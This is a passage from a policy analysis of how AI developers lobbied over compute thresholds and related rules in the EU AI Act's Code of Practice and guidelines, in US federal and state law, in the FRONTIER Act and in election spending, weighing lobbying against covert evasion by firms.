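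Microsoft's requests look more self-interested when taken together. The company acknowledged that a compute threshold can miss models that perform well with relatively little compute, but it proposed no way to cover them. A company worried only about an outdated number would presumably want those models covered too. Microsoft asked for a capability test as an "optional alternative" to compute, and a developer with a choice of tests will naturally pick the one that exempts its model.

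France and Germany openly argued for a higher threshold to help local companies. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP helps developers whose largest models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, and Mistral is the European company most likely to be in that position. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but helping a national champion is a different aim from keeping the threshold at the frontier, and it could justify an increase even if frontier models were using no more compute than before.

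The threshold hasn't changed in the 17 months since Microsoft's filing, even though two powerful governments and independent experts have backed a change and the procedure needs no new law. This suggests that p, the amount by which lobbying raises the chance of a change, can be small even in good conditions. But Microsoft only had to add two sentences to a paper it was sending anyway, so the request could have been worthwhile even if p was very small.

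Developers may also have stood to gain more than a delay of about 20 months. That estimate is based on a frontier developer's compute growing fourfold a year, and judging by the 2026 Claude models, it seems a developer can stay at the frontier with slower growth in compute.

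## What did developers win in the drafting of the EU's code and guidelines?

The EU's compute threshold stayed at 10^25, but two other documents, both published in July 2025, settled much of what it means in practice. The Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet the duties for systemic-risk models, and the European Commission's guidelines explain how to count training compute. Developers got more from these documents than from asking for a higher threshold, though they also lost several arguments.

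### Access to the drafters

The AI Act describes its duties broadly, and European standards bodies can take years to fill in the details. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the code as a bridge across that gap. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write it. They worked in four groups, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants and went through three drafts. The final text appeared two months after the Act's deadline, on 10 July 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

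Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, counted 15 American companies on the guest list, nearly half the total. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. About 350 other organizations could attend only the general meetings. They sent in questions beforehand and voted on which ones the organizers should take, but couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when the organizers told them to expect minor changes at most.

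Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could contribute through the same channels (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to accept, because *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk 2025) also describes workshops that admitted only model providers. Uuk isn't a neutral witness, since his employer, the Future of Life Institute, took part in the drafting and wanted a strong code. But he and Caroli called the workshops understandable, because the companies would have to carry out the measures. They objected that civil society didn't get the same treatment.

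In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but most of them never met the drafters in a small group. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), a few leading American companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text by late June. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission.

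Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that helped the Commission with the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These ties are weaker evidence of influence, because insiders said the consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments, and a professor of public management told the groups that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

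Developers also had leverage because the code is voluntary, and it would have embarrassed the Commission if the leading companies hadn't signed. Early in 2025 Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati thought officials had made signatures the measure of the code's success, which let companies dilute it by threatening not to sign. They also pointed out that the threat was weaker than it looked, since the Commission could give the code general validity without any signatures.

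### What changed between the drafts

The requests in the table come from lobbying papers by Google and Microsoft that the campaign groups saw, and from two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register: *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The last row applies to all general-purpose models, while the others apply only to systemic-risk models.

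| Duty | Earlier draft | What companies asked for | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Make it optional | Optional in the third draft |
| Outside evaluation | "Non-restrictive" access for evaluators, with time, engineering help and computing power | No mandatory outside assessment; a choice of methods, such as bug bounties | Mandatory, with exceptions |
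| Resources for safety | A set percentage of engineering hours | No set percentage | Adequate resources |
| Whistleblowers | Protections in the code itself | Nothing in either unsigned paper | A reference to existing EU law |
| Copyright checks on other companies' datasets | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" in the third draft |

The list of risks caused the loudest dispute. Meyer (2025) traced the changes across the drafts in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks. The second replaced disinformation with large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, and kept discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become optional. The third draft made it optional, along with risks to democratic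 processes.

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that "this was never the intention" of their agreement, and that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice. The Commission reserved its position until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the Parliament and one of the 13 experts, welcomed the letter's suggestions.

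The Act's definition of systemic risk could support either side. The companies could cite its limit to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, since small and old models discriminate too, while the lawmakers could cite its inclusion of foreseeable harm to fundamental rights. The unsigned papers also argued that the code should cover only what a developer can control in the model itself, leaving the rest to the firms that build products with it. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) answered that the Act requires model providers to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties other firms have.

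The final code moved partway back toward the lawmakers' position. Developers must always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination isn't one of the four, so a developer must assess it in depth only if it first concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination.

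Companies won less on outside evaluation, which the final code still requires apart from the two exceptions that CSIS described. A company that hoped to rely on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, didn't get that option.

The whistleblower change may matter most for covert exit. The final text refers only to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, and Soder and Prović write that this directive probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States. Many of the engineers who would know about a hidden training run are based there. If they are less willing to speak up, the chance of discovery (q in the earlier test) falls. It isn't clear that any company asked for this change.

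A change that matches a request may still have another cause. The American government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to push back against the code, and the Commission was already trying to cut red tape. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the code's political situation as challenging because of the Commission's effort to cut red tape. The evidence of company influence is strongest on discrimination, where two companies submitted the same wording and the drafters did what they asked, and on copyright, where the phrase "reasonable efforts" went from a lobbying paper's list of requests into the draft.

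### Which models count as general-purpose

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, opened a consultation on the guidelines in April 2025 with a working paper, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The Commission published the final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on 18 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

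The guidelines use a much lower threshold than 10^25 FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The working paper set this threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23.

Both numbers were meant to approximate the compute needed to train a model with about a billion parameters on a lot of data. The working paper gave four examples, ranging from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later decided that several of the smaller ones were unrepresentative, because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. It published a new list of eight models, all but one of which took about 10^23 FLOP or more. This is a sensible reason for the change that doesn't depend on lobbying.

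The increase helped the makers of small models. One of the April examples had 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which was above the proposed threshold but is below the final one. A frontier developer's main models use at least a hundred times more compute than either threshold. The Business Software Alliance had wanted a qualitative test instead of a numerical threshold, but the Commission kept a numerical threshold and raised it. Microsoft had asked for a capabilities test as an optional alternative, and the Commission said only that it might consider benchmarks in future.

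### Modified models

The guidelines also set out when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. In April the AI Office proposed a third of the fixed thresholds, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for the heavier ones. In July the Commission switched to a third of the compute used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, treats these as the same threshold, but they produce very different numbers.

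| Compute used for the original model | Modifier becomes a provider above (April) | Modifier becomes a provider above (July) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^23 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 3 × 10^21, or 3 × 10^24 for the heavier duties | 1.3 × 10^25 |

A Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't face all the obligations for making a small change, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original, a third of the fixed threshold applies instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can leave customers who modify the model with a stricter limit.

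The April paper also included the test that Microsoft disliked, which added a modifier's compute to the original model's when the original was below 10^25. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft also argued that modifiers may not know the original model's figure. That objection was weak, because the test applied only to modifiers that knew the figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office had good reason to include the test, since nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risks.

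Microsoft mostly won, because the final section on modifiers leaves the test out. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. Under the April draft, that company would have had the heavier duties, because the total is 1.1 × 10^25. Now it isn't a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute. If it added 4 × 10^24, it would become a provider and would apparently have to count the original compute too, because the guidelines include the compute behind any weights that a model builds on. So if one company trains a model and another modifies it, the total can reach about 1.3 × 10^25 without either having to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model.

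### Synthetic data and margins of error

The Commission mostly refused Microsoft's request to ignore the compute spent on generating synthetic data. Microsoft had also argued that nobody can isolate the compute used to generate the data that developers keep. A developer must count the compute for any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

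How the compute used to generate synthetic data is counted can decide whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, and keeps the best trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this step takes 8 × 10^24 operations. The developer then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the trillion it kept, which takes another 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.4 × 10^25, so the new model is presumed to pose systemic risks. The count would have been 6 × 10^24 under Microsoft's proposal, or 6.8 × 10^24 if only the generated data that the developer kept were included, and both are below the threshold.

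Developers have a lawful way around the rule, because compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count. The developer in the example could apparently stay below the threshold by publishing its data, but that would also give the data to competitors.

The Commission also left other computation out of the count, including failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of "parent" models used in distillation. If a developer spends 10^26 operations on a large model and distills it into a small one, those operations don't count toward the small model's total. This exclusion could benefit companies that sell a range of models more than the one Microsoft requested.

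Microsoft was more successful when it asked for flexibility in how companies estimate their compute. The April paper accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The final guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith and stay below the threshold. A dishonest developer could report the same figure, and the Commission would struggle to prove that the error was deliberate. Developers have to document their assumptions, but the lawyer Wouter Seinen had already complained in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* that it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit compute.

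The rules on when to estimate compute became stricter. In April the AI Office expected developers to estimate only their pre-training compute before a run began. The final guidelines call for an estimate of total training compute in advance, which matters more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of that total.

### Who signed and who refused

European companies made a last attempt to delay the rules. On 30 June, 33 founders and investors called the code "incomplete", and on 3 July, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause. The duties for general-purpose models still began to apply on 2 August. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the July letter, and his company signed the code within two weeks.

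Microsoft had asked for extra time for companies that signed the code, and the European Commission gave them some. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission gave up little by doing this, because it couldn't fine anyone until August 2026.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the big Chinese developers is on the list. Google signed but warned that the code risked slowing AI development in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

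Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It must show its compliance with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright in some other way. Some developers disliked other parts of the code more than the safety duties. One nonprofit representative told the campaign groups that the industry's resistance on outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

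Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta had lobbied against the drafts, and its early warning that it might not sign was part of that effort. The refusal is better described as open dissent, because it came after the text was final and concealed nothing.

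Meta's refusal to sign the code didn't exempt it from the Act, which still applies to any general-purpose model that Meta offers in the EU, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Orrick points out that the guidelines give no legal basis for expecting that information unless the Commission asks for it. Even so, refusing to sign makes closer inspection more likely, so a company that wanted to hide a training run would do better to sign.

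## Have developers removed thresholds through Washington?

The federal government has removed its own compute thresholds but, as of early December 2026, had not removed any state thresholds. It used 10^26 operations as a threshold in three measures between October 2023 and January 2025, and the Trump administration had dropped all three by the summer of 2025. Developers and their trade groups have asked Congress to preempt state laws, which could remove the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois at once. Congress has considered several versions of preemption but passed none.

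### The federal thresholds and how they ended

| Measure | What it required above 10^26 operations | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Reports on training plans, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce Department rule, September 2024 | The same kind of report every quarter | The department never adopted it |
| Export rule, January 2025 | A license to send a model's weights to much of the world | The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |

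President Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected the models' weights (learned parameters) from theft, and how the models had performed in safety tests. A much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

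The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. This made covert exit harder, because officials who knew about a cluster could ask what its owner was training on it. They lost this source of information when the order was revoked.

The Commerce Department's proposal would have made the reports quarterly. Each would have covered any training run or cluster above the thresholds that a company had under way or planned for the next six months, and the company would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

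Parts of the industry had opposed the reporting duty from the start. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called Biden's order an "AI Red Tape Wishlist" on the day he signed it. Critics also doubted that a law written to secure military supplies allowed the government to demand regular reports from software companies. The largest developers had less reason to object, because most had already made similar promises to the White House.

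Lobbying probably did little to end the order. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, together with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz had announced their support for Trump in the summer of 2024, citing Biden's AI policy as one reason. So developers' allies sought policy change through politics, but nobody can show that their support decided the election, and a Republican president would probably have revoked the order without it.

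The reporting duty ended even for developers that did not lobby, whereas the earlier test for voice and covert exit assumed that a rule stays in place unless the firm lobbies. The duty applied for about a year, when few if any models exceeded 10^26 operations, so a developer that complied and waited faced almost no burden.

Companies had more to do with the end of the export rule. Biden's officials issued it a week before he left office. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and it put the first export controls on model weights. The weight controls exempted open models, which anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so the real threshold would have risen as open models improved.

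Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", and Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the limits on chips for friendly countries. Trump hadn't campaigned on this rule, and chip makers and cloud companies complained about it for four months before the administration decided to rescind it, but their complaints were about chip sales. The 10^26 threshold for model weights was rescinded because it was in the same rule. Anthropic, whose weights it might have covered, had supported the rule and asked for parts of it to be stricter.

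### Asking Congress to override the states

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI plan. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with a federal agency in return for relief from state laws. Lehane proposed much the same bargain to California five months later. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state rules on frontier models.

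Neither company needed to name a specific threshold. SB 1047 had been vetoed, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had passed, so the companies were asking Washington to block state thresholds before any existed. If the research on the 2009 climate bill applies to AI, that should be easier than removing them later.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to a large tax and spending bill that would bar states from enforcing almost any AI regulation for ten years. The provision included no federal rules to replace the state laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to accept it.

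The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But Senate rules limit such a bill to provisions that concern the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants, so a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive the money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him but then abandoned it because she thought it didn't protect children and musicians well enough.

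FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, because supporters, including Cruz, joined the majority once they knew it would fail. Still, the proposal was so broad that it united people who disagreed about most other things. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed it. They were defending laws on deepfakes, fraud and child safety, and compute thresholds hardly came up. A request limited to frontier models might have met less resistance, though it would have attracted fewer supporters.

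Anthropic broke with the other large developers on the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt while AI was changing so quickly. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test their models, and he accepted that such a law could replace the states' rules. So Anthropic objected to preemption with nothing in its place. As with SB 53, this position fits its interests as well as its stated concern for safety.

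In November 2025, Republican leaders again sought support for language that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final text didn't include it.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. Eight days after the order, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

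The White House sent Congress a framework for legislation in March 2026. It was four pages of policy direction with no enforcement mechanism, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*. Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the five-year compromise, released her own much longer draft the same month. It would override at least some state AI laws but leave states some powers over consumer protection, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Her draft suggests that senators in the 99–1 vote objected more to one version of preemption than to preemption itself.

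### What preemption came to cost

The proposals became narrower over the next few months and included more federal regulation in exchange. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI, a research organization. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

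| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost any law regulating AI | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | Three years | Safety frameworks, audits and penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits, outside verification and incident reports | No end date in the sponsors' summary | The same, plus continuous outside assessment of the largest developers and emergency orders |

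Roll Call reported that the June draft expressly left states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. The draft was less clear about frontier safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as Illinois's SB 315. But that law puts duties on frontier model developers, so a court could well have decided that it regulates development.

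According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors wanted one national standard and argued that a lasting policy needs support from both parties. The usual argument for uniformity is that companies can't follow 50 different laws. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, at least for frontier developers, because the three state frontier laws now share their thresholds and differ only in their duties.

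Critics of the draft doubted that the exchange was fair. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Under a ceiling, a state that discovers a new danger has to wait for Congress instead of adding protections itself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the sponsors' effort but wanted states to keep leading. Another objection, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), was that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

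A good reply to Haworth is that a strong federal standard that states can't exceed may protect people better than weak state minimums. Most states have no frontier law, and a federal agency can examine classified threats that a state office can't. Whether it would protect people better depends on whether federal officials enforce the law and keep it current. The critics' worry is reasonable, since Congress hadn't passed any frontier AI law by then.

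### The threshold in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would restore a federal compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Like the state laws, the bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

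The bill then sorts developers above the threshold by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, a "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A company must meet both the revenue and spending figures, and both tests count affiliates.

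These tests don't cover the same companies as California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue. The table compares four invented companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations and steady yearly revenue.

| Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Duties in California | Duties under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | Lighter | Lighter |
| $600 million | $2 billion | Lighter | Large developer |
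| $6 billion | $900 million | Heavier | Lighter |
| $60 billion | $40 billion | Heavier | Very large developer |

The second company is a fast-growing start-up that California mostly exempts, and the third is a profitable firm that trains one big model as a sideline. The federal test arguably treats both more sensibly than California's does. But under both tests, a laboratory that has raised billions and sells nothing has only the lighter duties.

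All developers above the compute threshold would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether they were reducing catastrophic risks enough, and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. California and New York had dropped audits from their laws, so a developer that wanted preemption to escape state duties would have faced heavier federal ones.

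The FRONTIER Act also sets higher penalties. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, whereas the Act allows up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A developer that concealed a model and so failed to publish one required report for a year could be fined up to $365 million. The higher fines raise S, the cost of exposure in the earlier test. Yearly audits and standing access for outside verifiers should raise q, the chance of discovery, at least for developers large enough to be subject to them.

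Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) favors developers over the long term. It lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the bill gives the official no power to lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review whether an increase "is warranted" and publish the conclusion.

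This is hard to reconcile with the instructions for setting the thresholds. The Under Secretary must set them to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If better algorithms called for a lower threshold, the Under Secretary could only report that no increase was warranted and leave the threshold unchanged until Congress acted.

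The bill's definition of a frontier model would already leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models, as the state laws' definitions do. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold in either direction, as could the agency in SB 1047, but the Under Secretary could make only the change that a lobbying developer would request.

The bill would also stop states from filling the gap with new duties of the same kind. Trahan's summary says the preemption clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the clause forbids "new substantive obligations", and all three were already law when she introduced the bill, so lawyers could dispute whether it would override them. The clause preserves general laws, laws that protect minors, and rules about how people use AI.

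Safety groups liked this version better. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Purser also credited the sponsors with responding to feedback, so developers weren't the only ones who influenced the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less enthusiastic in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

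### Where Congress stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a broader bill. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would apply to the models with the most advanced capabilities, but the senators hadn't published a text, so it was unclear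 whether it would use a compute threshold. They were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

The talks didn't last. In mid-September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said Congress could not pass an AI bill before the midterm elections, and probably not in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He tried to pass a short bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, but the Senate blocked it. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

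The president was part of the difficulty. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quoted him saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He has wanted to override state laws since 2025. But preemption needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and the Democrats who have been open to it want federal duties in return, which he may find too strict.

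The midterms made preemption without new duties even less likely. Democrats won both chambers, and by 19 November there had still been little movement on federal standards (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Trump had said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Also on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter in which the Colorado Democrat asked candidates for majority leader to have an AI plan ready on their first day. The letter, which didn't mention preemption, called for independent evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

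The new Congress meets in January, just after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. From then on, supporters of preemption will be trying to remove rules that companies already follow in three states, which weakens the claim that compliance is impractical. Companies will also have already done some of the work of complying, such as writing a safety framework.

### Spending on elections

Some developers and investors tried to change who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group supports candidates of both parties who favor a single national approach to AI and opposes those who want strict state rules.

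Its first public target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. An affiliated committee ran advertisements about his past work at the data company Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities, a damaging subject in a Democratic primary but unrelated to compute thresholds. The choice suggests that the group didn't expect voters to turn against a candidate for regulating AI. Bores cited the attacks in his campaign as evidence that the industry feared him.

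The campaign couldn't have removed New York's threshold, because the legislature had passed the RAISE Act five months before the group named him. It makes more sense as a warning. A state legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor the next bill, and the group would then not have to lobby against it. This influence is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

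Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on state elections. One committee covers California, and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, supports candidates in other states. Choosing states over Washington makes sense if Meta doubts that Congress will pass preemption, because friendlier state legislatures would be useful either way.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and opposes preemption without strong federal rules. Anthropic's donation therefore offset some of the money from other developers, much as in Kang's study of energy lobbying.

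Leading the Future had backed candidates in both parties, so the Democratic majority after the November elections doesn't show that its candidates lost. Steinhauser told Giella that voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech", but he runs a safety group. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. That question combines safety with worries about data centers, including electricity bills and water, so the answers don't reliably show what voters think of rules for frontier models. They do suggest that voting to remove state protections is riskier for a member of Congress now than it was in 2025.

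### Control without a threshold

The end of Biden's order left no general federal reporting duty for frontier models, but the government still intervened in some releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

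Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers can't look up which models it covers. Under Biden's order, a company planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations knew in advance that it was below the general threshold, but now it may not learn the government's view until the model is ready to sell.

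Losing an important model for 19 days probably costs a frontier developer far more than filing a quarterly report would have. Official discretion can still suit a company on good terms with the officials in charge, and it lets the government respond to a dangerous ability that no compute threshold would catch. But an official who can restrict any release can make new demands for the next one. This resembles the holdup problem in Harstad and Svensson's model, except that no bribe is involved.

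Developers can lawfully stay below a threshold only if they know where it is, and they gain little by hiding training compute if officials act on what a model can do. They can still lobby, but they have to keep lobbying the particular people who decide about their models, and their competitors can do the same.

The FRONTIER Act would limit this power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model by finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

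Trahan's summary calls this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model on those grounds. After the events of June, a developer might value that protection more than preemption, and might accept a 10^26 threshold and yearly audits to get it. But the protection covers only restrictions that officials justify by imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

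## What does lobbying cost, and what would covert evasion cost?

Large AI companies spend millions of dollars a year lobbying in Washington, but only a small part of that goes toward compute thresholds. The cost of hiding a training run is much harder to estimate. The main laws set maximum fines, and the companies' market values give some idea of how much more they could lose if a regulator caught them.

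### Lobbying budgets

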